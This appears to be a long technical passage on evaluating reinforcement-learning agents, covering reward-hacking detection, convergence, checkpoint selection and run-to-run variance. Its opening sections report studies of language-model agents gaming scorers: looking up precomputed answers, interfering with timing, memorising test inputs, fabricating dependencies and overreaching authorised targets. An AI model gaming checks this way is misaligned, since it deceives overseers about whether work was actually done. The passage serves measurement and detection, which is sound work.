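Early figures come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's model o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and in about 30% on another, RE-Bench, where it could see the entire scoring code. When one task asked for a fast program, o3 wrote code that looked up the answer the scorer had already computed and interfered with the scorer's timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

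Instructions made little difference to how often o3 gamed one of METR's tasks. It did so in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer likely intended, according to METR's figures as reproduced in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). METR made 20 runs per prompt, so the difference is only three runs.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures gaming by changing the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent can then pass only by breaking the instructions, so its pass rate shows how often it cheats. GPT-5 cheated on 54.0% of one set of tasks. Anthropic later ran its own test with impossible coding problems, as summarised in *Reward Hacking*, an online digest. Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0% of the problems and Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%. Adding an instruction against gaming lowered these rates to 37.5%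 and 20.0% respectively, a larger effect than METR's instruction had on o3.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used two sets of tests for each of 30 programming projects, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agent sees tests that check features one at a time. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, as a real user would. The measure is

reward hacking gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

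All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that memorised the test inputs.

This gap probably overstates gaming, because it also includes failures that don't involve gaming. An agent that builds every feature correctly but can't make them work together also has a large gap. That may be why weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, whereas more capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*.

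The way evaluators count runs in which the agent cheated can greatly change a result. METR (2026) estimated the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup.

| Treatment of gamed runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
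|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

Newer results are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test with difficult or impossible tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. That test measures overreach, so it is only indirect evidence about gaming. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (November 2026) reports that agents setting up existing software wrote their own replacements for missing components so that the tests would pass. They did this less when told not to, but didn't stop.

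### Four checks, in order

Before training, the evaluator should choose a measure of success that training will never use. In the warehouse, a person could count the different parcels that packers receive in good condition. This count must not depend on the scanner that triggers the reward. Moumni and colleagues caught one of their later defects only by comparing the agent's own records with direct readings from the simulator. The defect was that cars never left after charging, so the charging stations had stayed full for 585 consecutive episodes.

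A measure separate from the reward also misses some failures, and it stops being an independent check once engineers use it to choose between policies. It may also not show how the agent got its result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that retrieve the original developers' fix instead of working out their own. A copied fix would pass both visible and hidden tests.

The next check is to score some trivial policies, such as standing still, acting at random or repeating one action. If any of them rivals a competent policy, something is wrong with the reward. For example, if the engineers raised the penalty for a collision from 50 to 500, a robot that delivers in 40 seconds and collides once on 40% of its trips would average 60 − 200 = −140. One that never leaves the dock would still get −120, so training would favour staying there. Some of Pan and colleagues' *Riverraid*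 agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which earned a high reward for survival. Testing simple policies first might have revealed the bug, but they would not reveal an exploit that takes skill, like the boat's well-timed circles.

After training, someone should watch the rollouts with the highest returns. A robot that doesn't game the reward could earn at most a few hundred points in 120 seconds, so a return of 2,880 would stand out. METR searched for gaming on RE-Bench this way. It then inspected every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found gaming and discovered many more cases. The first search had missed many of these because the attempts failed and scored poorly.

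High scores don't help identify suspicious runs when tasks are scored only pass or fail. For those tasks, METR had another language model read the transcripts and flag suspicious runs for people to review. METR compared the two methods on one set of runs by an older model. Neither method found all five known cases: both found the same two, the language model alone found two more, and the search through high scores alone found one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting loopholes so that software can record with certainty whether an agent uses them. This method doesn't detect the use of other loopholes.

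Finally, the evaluator should plot the return and the independent measure together over the course of training. For the robot with the faulty scanner, the numbers might look like this (they are fictional, and assume no collisions):

| Training steps | Mean return | Different parcels delivered per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −90 | 0.3 |
| 2 million | 80 | 2.0 |
| 3 million | 150 | 2.7 |
| 4 million | 1,900 | 0.6 |
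| 5 million | 2,700 | 0.1 |

The parcel count shows that the robot was most useful at 3 million steps, although training appeared to go well throughout when judged by the return alone. Abrupt changes like this one are easy to miss if the evaluator tests only a few checkpoints. If both measures share a fault, such as relying on the same scanner, the two curves will rise together and the plot won't reveal it. The plot also won't reveal a policy that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. That problem may become visible only in new environments, where bonuses for partial progress can also hide failed tasks.

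A correlation between the two measures cannot replace the plot. Pan and colleagues calculated it over 30 rollouts of each policy and found that it was usually strongly positive, even for policies that gamed the proxy. This is probably because rollouts of one policy differ mainly in their circumstances. Light traffic, for example, improves both speed and commute times, whatever the policy does.

If an independent measure is impractical to use often, evaluators can compare the new policy's actions with those of an older policy they trust. Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors of this kind. Each did well on some tasks but was little better than guessing on at least one other.

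### When the return is the right measure

Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who compares learning algorithms may not need any of these checks. The aim then is to find out how well an algorithm optimises whatever objective it receives, so discovering a loophole is a good sign. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for this purpose, and the circling boat scored higher than a boat that finished the course. A researcher can fairly report that result, as long as nobody reads it as evidence that the agent is good at racing.

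Krakovna and colleagues add that a stronger algorithm may find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, so a correct reward becomes more important as algorithms improve. Comparing returns makes sense only if every algorithm had the same reward function, and the agents in the charging benchmark did not.

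## Deciding when training has converged and which checkpoint to keep

Engineers often stop training when it has "converged", which can mean that the score has stopped rising, that the policy has stopped changing, or that the policy is close to the best possible. A policy that no longer changes has a constant expected return, but a flat score doesn't imply that the policy has stopped changing or that it is close to the best possible. For example, a robot that never leaves the dock can stay at −120 for millions of steps, even though better policies exist.

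It is hard to tell during training whether the return has stopped rising. Echevarrieta and colleagues located the start of the plateau in 210 training runs, but only after the runs had ended. They defined it as the point after which the return stayed close to the best return still to come, and they trained for 50% longer than usual to give a plateau time to appear. On average, the plateau began 31% of the way through the run on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and 85% of the way through on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. A training length copied from another task may therefore be far too long or too short.

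### When convergence is provable

The best-known guarantee concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q(s, a), the discounted return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The original version keeps its estimates in a look-up table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves one entry towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′:

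Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over all actions b, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The discount factor is below 1, or every episode is certain to end eventually.
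- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely many times.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum grows without limit, so an estimate can recover from any starting error. Their squares add up to about 0.64, so the effect of random rewards dies away. A constant step size of 0.1 breaks the condition, and the estimates keep fluctuating when rewards are random. Once the table is correct, the agent acts optimally by choosing the action with the highest entry in each state, so all three kinds of convergence occur together.

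In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) checked a version of this theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, partly because several published convergence proofs in the field had contained serious errors.

The theorem does not give a finite point at which training can stop. It also requires endless exploration, and Watkins and Dayan note that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less exploration. An action the agent has stopped trying might be the best one.

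### Why the proof doesn't cover neural networks

A warehouse robot can't use a table with a separate entry for every state, because a scanner with 20 beams that each distinguish ten distances has 10²⁰ possible readings, most of which the robot would never see. A neural network instead estimates values from features that many states share, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Watkins and Dayan already warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

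*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states and γ = 0.99. State 1 always leads to state 2, which always leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so the correct value of both states is zero. The learner estimates the values of states 1 and 2 as θ and 2θ, where θ is the only number it can adjust.

Suppose θ is 1. An update in state 1 compares the estimate, 1, with its target, 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and raises θ. This also raises the estimate for state 2, so the next target is higher still. Updates in state 2 lower θ, but only weakly, because they compare 2 with 1.98. If 99% of the updates are in state 1, the average change in θ per update is

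α·θ·[0.99 × 1 × (1.98 − 1) + 0.01 × 2 × (1.98 − 2)] ≈ 0.97·α·θ

With α = 0.1, θ grows by nearly 10% per update and exceeds 10,000 after 100 updates. If each state had its own table entry, the entry for state 2 would shrink to zero on its own, and the entry for state 1 would follow. Even with a single θ, the estimates would shrink if the data came from an agent that followed this route, because it would spend nearly all its time in state 2.

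Sutton and Barto use the term "deadly triad" for the combination of estimates that share parameters, targets that depend on other estimates (bootstrapping), and data from a different policy than the one the agent is learning about (off-policy learning). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes any two of these as safe together, but *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions an example in which learning diverges even with on-policy data.

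In practice, neural networks seldom diverge without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) tested deep Q-learning where correct values had to lie between −100 and 100. In many runs the estimates quickly rose far beyond this range but then shrank back to plausible sizes, and none grew without bound. Theorists have found variants of Q-learning that are provably stable when the estimates are weighted sums of features. However, according to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), Q-learning without a table is still not fully understood.

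A flat learning curve does not guarantee that a neural network's policy is close to optimal. In Ibrahim and colleagues' benchmark, where the optimum was known, the policies had extra costs many times the optimal cost.

### What can happen on a plateau

A policy can keep changing while its score stays flat. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that in a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single network update changes the preferred action in about 10% of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that training on one batch of data also shifts the network's outputs for states outside the batch. Two checkpoints with the same average return may therefore fail in different situations. To check for this, an evaluator can feed a fixed set of observations to successive checkpoints and count how often the chosen action differs.

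A score can also collapse after a long plateau with no sign of trouble in the measures that engineers watch during training. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained networks on 872 episodes of LunarLander flown by people to predict what happens next. A planner then used each network to choose actions by simulating 25 steps ahead. In one run, the planner's return, averaged over neighbouring checkpoints, peaked at 153 after 310 passes through the data and collapsed after 380. The validation loss, which is the network's prediction error on episodes kept out of training, kept falling during the collapse.

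Five of eight runs with identical code but different seeds collapsed in this way. With the same seed, training collapsed on one model of graphics card but not on another. Smolyanskiy and Shock searched for a warning sign that wouldn't require running the planner. None of 108 candidate statistics passed a test against chance, and the most promising one failed on 12 new runs. In an earlier version of the paper, they had claimed from a single run that one such statistic predicted performance, but they withdrew the claim. Among five runs they compared, the one with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best return.

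The rate of five in eight may not apply elsewhere, because these networks learned from a fixed set of recordings and none of eight runs on another task, Reacher, collapsed. But the result is a good reason to run the agent before concluding from a falling loss that it is improving.

One possible cause of a late decline is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn from new data. Dohare and colleagues identified it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). Reinforcement learning is prone to it because the data change whenever the policy does. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) treats each update as effectively the start of a new task and proposes a remedy that maintains the size of the gradients, the signals that adjust the network's weights.

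Later findings make it harder to attribute a late drop to lost plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise. Plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, and in the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates became the main cause of failure. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that how much plasticity PPO agents lose depends significantly on how random their policy is.

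Resetting part of the network, one of the remedies that Bordne and Biedenkapp tested, can also serve as a rough check on a plateau. If a stalled agent beats its old score after a reset, the plateau was not the highest score possible on the task.

### Summing up a learning curve

Because scores can rise, stall and fall, the result of a training run depends on how the evaluator summarises its learning curve. Suppose two runs of the warehouse robot produce these fictional scores:

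| Training steps | Run X | Run Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 | −20 |
| 2 million | 70 | 20 |
| 3 million | 75 | 45 |
| 4 million | 60 | 60 |
| 5 million | 50 | 72 |

The usual summaries disagree about which run is better:

| Summary | Run X | Run Y | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 50 | 72 | Ending well |
| Best score | 75 | 72 | Reaching a peak at any time |
| Area under the curve, as an average | 59 | 35 | Learning early and staying good |
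| Time to reach 60 | 2 million | 4 million | Early progress only |
| Regret, as an average shortfall from 88 | 29 | 53 | Losing little reward while learning |

The 88 is the upper limit calculated earlier for the robot's average return. Regret is this reference minus the average, so when two runs share a reference, regret always ranks them in the same order as the area under the curve. Unlike the area, regret shows how much reward the agent gave up.

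If the robot trains in a simulator, its mistakes there do little harm, and the owner cares mainly about the final policy. If it learns on the warehouse floor, every training episode moves a real parcel, so the area under the learning curve or the regret is more relevant. The time to reach a threshold is useful when any policy above a certain standard will do. A noisy score can cross the threshold by luck, so it is safer to require several checkpoints in a row above it. None of these summaries measures how much the curve swings during training, so fluctuation and drawdown need to be measured separately.

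When training stops can also change which algorithm looks better. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, trained several algorithms on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with ten runs each. SAC led TQC by 8,052 to 7,006 after 300,000 steps, but TQC led by 17,459 to 15,526 after 5 million.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Saving checkpoints lets the owner of run X install the policy from 3 million steps instead of the one from 5 million. Echevarrieta and colleagues compared three ways to choose. They trained PPO with 30 seeds on each of seven simulated control tasks and estimated the true return of every policy along the way from 500 episodes. The rules were:

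- keep the last policy;
- keep the policy with the highest average over the 50 most recent training episodes;
- keep the policy with the highest average over five separate validation episodes, testing only as many policies as about 20% of the cost of training allows.

They measured the accuracy of each choice as

(return of the chosen policy − worst return in the run) / (best return in the run − worst return in the run)

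For the validation rule, they took the best return from a longer run, because the time spent testing could have been used for more training.

Dividing the runs into an early, a middle and a plateau phase gave 21 combinations of task and phase. The median accuracy of the validation rule was above 0.75 in all 21, and that of the other two rules was above 0.75 in 20. Keeping the last policy was therefore almost as good by this threshold, but a policy with an accuracy of 0.75 can have a much lower return than the best policy in the run. If the warehouse robot's return ranges from −120 to 75 during a run, a policy with an accuracy of 0.75 has a return of about 26, compared with 75 for the best.

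The rules differed most in unstable runs. When the last policy's performance had fallen less than a quarter of the way from the run's peak to its average, the policy chosen by the validation rule beat it in 66% of comparisons, excluding ties. When performance had fallen at least three quarters of the way, the validation rule's choice won every time.

Training episodes were a poor guide for choosing a policy because they mix successive policies, include random exploration, and are the same episodes the algorithm uses to adjust the policy. Testing each policy on more than five validation episodes didn't help, because the budget then covered fewer policies. These results come from one algorithm, and the best balance between episodes per policy and number of policies tested may differ for others.

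Fujimoto and colleagues ranked checkpoints by their worst test episode instead of their average. This penalises unreliable policies and saves time, since testing can stop as soon as one episode falls below the current best checkpoint's minimum. But a short test can miss rare failures. The earlier policy A earns 80 on a clean trip and 30 on the 4% of trips with a collision, while policy B always earns 78. In 20 episodes, A has a 44% chance of no collisions, in which case its minimum would be 80 and it would rank above B.

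### The best checkpoint's score is too high

Choosing the highest score also selects for luck, as in the earlier example of the warehouse operator's five policies. Suppose 20 checkpoints from a plateau all have a true expected return of 70. The evaluator runs 100 rollouts of each, and the returns have a standard deviation of 30, so each measured mean has a standard error of 3. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 20 means will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

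70 + 1.87 × 3 ≈ 75.6

The highest-scoring checkpoint is no better than the others. The usual 95% confidence interval around its score would miss the true value about 40% of the time instead of 5%. With 100 checkpoints, the expected maximum would rise to 77.5, so saving more checkpoints raises the reported best score even if training does not improve the agent.

The remedy is again to select the checkpoint on one set of episodes and report its score on another. Over 100 new episodes, the selected checkpoint's expected mean score is 70, because good luck in the selection episodes doesn't carry over. If a disappointing new score leads the evaluator to pick another checkpoint, the new episodes become part of the selection, and the final report needs a third set.

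Selection is still worthwhile when checkpoints differ. If their true returns also varied around 70 with a standard deviation of 3, the winner's measured score would average about 77.9 and its true return about 74, so half of its measured lead over 70 would be real.

Smolyanskiy and Shock compared an agent trained inside one of their predictive networks with an agent trained directly in LunarLander, choosing the best of 20 checkpoints for each. The first agent scored 217.5 and the second 193.0 on the episodes used to choose the checkpoints, but on 100 new episodes they scored 189.5 and 183.7. The lead shrank from 24 points to 6 (95% confidence interval −24 to 32), and Smolyanskiy and Shock now describe the agents as matching. The same selection bias has distorted published comparisons between algorithms.

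### When new episodes are expensive

New episodes are much harder to collect on a physical robot. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) trained the Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk in a simulator. In one run, the reward peaked at around 3,000 iterations, dipped slightly, and then stayed within a limited range until training ended at 20,000. Khor and Weng say that practitioners usually deal with such a plateau by trying several high-scoring policies on the real robot and keeping one that works well.

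To find a better way to decide which policies to try, researchers had a real robot step in place under 13 policies, ranked the policies by their real scores, and compared this order with several predictions. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation with the real scores was negative for the training reward and below 0.25 for separate tests in simulation.

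Khor and Weng's method takes the rewards recorded in simulation and calculates how low their average could fall if low-reward moments were more common. A parameter, k, limits how far the mix of situations may shift. Ranking the policies by this pessimistic average gave a correlation of up to 0.55.

They also present a proof that the pessimistic ranking is always at least as reliable as the simulator's own, but the proof is flawed. It relies on an upper bound for the error of each estimate:

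|real average − estimated average| ≤ C·√variance

Khor and Weng conclude that the pessimistic estimate has a smaller error because its lower variance gives it a smaller bound, but an estimate with a smaller bound on its error can still have a larger error. If the real average is 70, a simulator's estimate of 72 with a bound of 20 has an error of 2, while a pessimistic estimate of 60 with a bound of 10 has an error of 10. The pessimistic estimate can also have a higher variance, because making a rare failure more common usually increases the variance.

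The theorem fails even for a perfect simulator. Suppose the simulator correctly ranks policy A, which averages 78, above policy C, which always earns 77. If the pessimistic calculation raises A's collision rate from 4% to 10%, A's average drops to 75 while C's stays at 77, so the calculation ranks them in the wrong order. Khor and Weng acknowledge that the pessimistic distribution need not be closer to the real one.

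The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments, which are encouraging but small. In a test of five policies on uneven ground, scored for stability, the correlation with the real ranking rose from −0.3 to as much as 0.9. A random ordering of five policies has about a 4% chance of reaching 0.9 or higher. With a broader reward, the simulator's ranking already matched the real one exactly. The size of the improvement depended on k. Khor and Weng compared values of k against a real ranking they already had, but someone choosing a policy for a new robot would have to set k without one.

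## Measuring stability within and between training runs

A score can fluctuate during one training run, as in run X above, which climbed to 75 and fell back to 50. Scores can also differ between runs of the same algorithm with the same settings. To measure either kind of instability, an evaluator needs to know which differences remain after fixing the random seed.

### What a seed controls

The same seed always gives the same sequence of random numbers, but *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that this alone does not guarantee the same result from the program.

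In reinforcement learning, random numbers typically determine the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions, the batches of stored experience that the agent learns from, and chance events in the environment. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each of these its own seed in a version of DQN. They also switched the graphics processor (GPU) to a mode in which it always calculates in the same way. Five agents that trained like this on the Atari game *Breakout* ended with identical scores. Nagarajan and colleagues then let one source of randomness vary at a time, with five runs for each:

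| What varied | Standard deviation of final scores, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Batches of experience | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 16.9% |
| Chance events in the game | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 43.6% |

Five runs give only a rough estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true figure for GPU arithmetic could be between about 7% and 36%. The figure for chance events comes from a harder version of the game, in which all the agents scored much lower.

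The agents in the GPU row shared every seed, but their scores still differed. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary. The order affects the sum because computers store a limited number of digits. If a machine kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Such differences are tiny at first, but once one of them changes an action, the agent collects and learns from different experience.

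A deterministic mode makes runs repeatable only on one machine. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism from the stronger property of bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two machines with different GPUs and software versions, the learning curves differed. A seed that produces a good policy on one computer may therefore produce a bad one on another. Recording seeds helps engineers reproduce a bug, but they need repeated runs to measure how much an algorithm's results vary.

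### Swings within one run

Chan and colleagues proposed three measures of how much a score swings during training. The evaluator tests the policy at regular intervals and then:

1. subtracts each score from the next one, which gives a list of changes;
2. takes the interquartile range (IQR) of the changes within a window that slides along the run;
3. takes the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the changes, which is the average of the worst drops from one test to the next;
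4. subtracts the highest score so far from each score, which gives the drawdown, and takes the CVaR of the drawdowns.

Here are the results for runs X and Y from the earlier example. With so few tests, one window covers the whole run.

| | Run X | Run Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 40, 70, 75, 60, 50 | −20, 20, 45, 60, 72 |
| Changes | +30, +5, −15, −10 | +40, +25, +15, +12 |
| Drawdowns | 0, 0, 0, −15, −25 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
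| IQR of the scores | 20 | 40 |
| IQR of the changes | 22.5 | 14.5 |
| CVaR of the changes, worst quarter | −15 | +12 |
| CVaR of the drawdowns, worst fifth | −25 | 0 |

The interquartile range of the scores makes run Y look twice as unstable as run X, although Y only improved. Using the changes in score between consecutive tests instead removes most of the effect of a steady upward trend. Drawdown measures the fall from an earlier peak, so it captures losses that build up over several tests. Run X never lost more than 15 points between consecutive tests, but it ended 25 points below its peak.

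Part of any measured swing comes from random variation in the rollouts. In the earlier example of 20 equally good checkpoints, each score had a standard error of 3, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.2. The IQR of the changes would be about 6 even though the policy's performance never changed. The scores would also show an apparent drawdown, because the highest of the 20 overestimates performance on average. An evaluator can measure this noise by testing one checkpoint 20 times and calculating the same statistics.

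The measures also depend on how often the evaluator tests the agent. Chan and colleagues divide each change by the number of training steps between tests, and conclude that only the drawdown measure requires a fixed schedule. This works for a smooth trend, but they also found that learning curves behave more like a sum of random shocks. If the shocks are independent, quadrupling the interval between tests only doubles the typical change, so dividing by the interval makes the run look half as unstable. It is safer to test every run on the same schedule and to report that schedule along with the window size and the length of the run.

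One recent language model had an extreme drawdown during training. When companies train language models by reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights. Both calculate the probability of every token (a word or part of a word), but they add numbers in different orders and so get slightly different results. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) found that the typical discrepancy was 65–96% as large as the typical effect of one training update. In their run with a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition peaked near step 220 and then fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300.

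When Zhu and colleagues made the two programs' results identical, training kept improving for all 300 steps. They ran each version only once, so chance could have played a part. But a run with a standard correction for the mismatch also collapsed, which makes rounding a more plausible cause.

### Differences between runs

To measure variation between runs, Chan and colleagues smooth each learning curve, so that swings within a run don't count twice, and then take the interquartile range (IQR) of the scores across runs at each stage of training. They also average the final scores of the worst runs, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

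In a comparison of five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task, SAC and TD3 had the best median scores during training and were about equal. SAC did better than TD3 on every reliability measure taken during training. After training, though, both did relatively badly on the measures of spread and worst cases across rollouts of a fixed policy. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly better median score than IQN, another variant of DQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

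The reliability ranking of algorithms can also change with the task. *A2Perf* (Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2025) used the same measures on a simulated four-legged robot. PPO was more stable during training, but SAC walked more consistently afterwards. A published ranking is therefore a weak guide to a new task, and Chan and colleagues recommend measuring reliability in the environment of interest where possible.

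Rollout noise also inflates differences between runs. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compared agents with and without memory in small grid worlds, most of the variation between runs was real. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in success would take 43 seeds, and testing each trained agent three more times would reduce this only to 36. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), by contrast, most of the variation on individual benchmarks arose because they were small, with 50 to 127 tasks each. Three nearly identical training runs of a language-model agent differed by 2.7 to 5.3 points on these benchmarks, but their average scores were within 2 points of each other.

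Some language-model training varies little between seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write programs, the standard deviation over three seeds was at most about 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. One likely reason is that each model's runs started from the same pretrained weights. However, three runs are too few to rule out occasional collapses.

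### Spread is different from uncertainty

Many papers report a confidence interval or a standard error around the average learning curve. Like the interval for policy A's rollouts earlier, this band narrows as researchers add runs, even if the runs differ as much as before. A narrow band therefore doesn't necessarily mean that all the runs went similarly, though readers may interpret it that way.

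The standard deviation can be a misleading measure of spread when results don't follow a bell curve. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC agents 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks and scored each run by its average return over all of training. By a statistical test, only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. Many of the others were lopsided or had two peaks.

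In one task, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright. About 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored close to zero, and all of these lay outside the band from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it. Simple algebra explains why. Suppose a share p of the runs fails, and the successful runs all score d points more than the failed ones. Then

distance from the mean down to the failed runs = (1 − p)·d

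standard deviation = √(p·(1 − p))·d

If training runs form two tight groups, and a fraction p of the runs, less than half, score d lower than the rest, the smaller group lies (1 − p)·d below the mean. This distance is always greater than the standard deviation. For p = 0.3, the distance is 0.7·d and the standard deviation is about 0.46·d. A band of one standard deviation around the mean therefore always misses the smaller group, however badly its runs went.

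Tanaka and Mahmood propose a measure based on percentiles instead:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Min-max IPR-90, where IPR stands for interpercentile range, measures the spread of the middle 90% of runs and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. On 21 tasks where every algorithm tested made reasonable progress, the average spread was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. TD-MPC2 and TD-MPC learn a model of the environment and plan with it. For comparison, the largest value in the experiments with ordinary supervised learning, such as image classification, was 5%.

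A small spread can also mean that every run failed. A robot that stays at the dock in every run would have a spread of zero. Tanaka and Mahmood left out 27 tasks for this reason. Anyone who reports the spread should report the median next to it. For tasks whose highest and lowest possible scores are unknown, they used the extremes from their own experiments, so adding an unusually good or bad algorithm to the study would change every algorithm's figure on those tasks.

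Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which are designed to contain a stated share of all the runs an algorithm could produce, such as 90%, with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The calculation starts from percentiles of the observed scores and widens the range to allow for the limited number of runs. With 100 runs, one standard version extends from the second-lowest score to the third-highest.

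Tanaka and Mahmood consider this extra step unnecessary for describing variation and harder to interpret. With 100 runs the two ranges are similar, so the simpler one is adequate, but with ten runs they are very different. Even the range from the lowest to the highest of ten scores has only a 26% chance of covering 90% of all possible runs, and reaching 95% confidence without assuming a distribution takes at least 46 runs. The percentile formula still gives a range for ten runs, but it doesn't account for the small sample.

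Tanaka and Mahmood plot every learning curve faintly and highlight the runs whose scores are at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. This avoids the problem that when some runs succeed and others fail, the average curve lies between the two groups and resembles neither.

### Ten runs and several summaries

Suppose ten training runs produce these final scores on a scale from 0 to 1,000:

900, 905, 910, 895, 890, 915, 885, 30, 20, 10

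Seven runs succeeded and three failed. The usual summaries are useful for different decisions:

| Summary | Value | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 636 | Whether to install each new policy without testing it |
| Median | 892.5 | What to expect from a typical run |
| IQM (two runs cut at each end) | 751 | How to combine results from many tasks |
| Standard deviation | 425 | How many runs a precise mean requires |
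| Mean of the worst three | 20 | How much protection a failed run calls for |
| Share of failed runs | 3 in 10 | How many runs to start |
| 5th-to-95th percentile range | 90% of the scale | Whether results vary more than on other tasks |

No run scored near the mean of 636. The mean is still the right measure for a company that trains a separate policy for each of 100 warehouses and installs them all untested, because its total score would be about 100 × 636. If the company tested the policies first, it would discard the failures and do much better.

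The interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of the results, is a poor choice for these ten runs. It includes one of the three failures, so it represents neither the successful runs nor the failed ones. If that run had scored 900, the IQM would have been 896, with no sign that the other two had failed. Patterson and colleagues explain that the IQM is most useful across collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible ones would distort the average. When all the runs are on one task, cutting the worst results may remove the failures the evaluator most needs to know about.

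Measures of spread also differ. The IQR is 660, but the median absolute deviation is only 15, because more than half the runs are close to the median. Chan and colleagues prefer the IQR partly because it suits lopsided distributions better. The band of one standard deviation around the mean extends from 211 to 1,061, so it excludes all three failures and goes above the highest possible score.

The standard formula gives 332 to 940 as the 95% confidence interval for the mean. With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 611 to 661, a range that contains none of the runs. A new run would still have a 30% chance of failing, despite the precise estimate of the mean. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%.

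### Sensitivity to settings

Results can also be unstable because they depend on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the size of each update to the network. DQN has 16 of them and Rainbow 25, according to Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. They define an algorithm's sensitivity as

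(average score with settings tuned separately for each task) − (average score with the best single setting for all tasks)

Suppose engineers try three update sizes in two warehouses and get these normalised scores:

| Update size | Warehouse 1 | Warehouse 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
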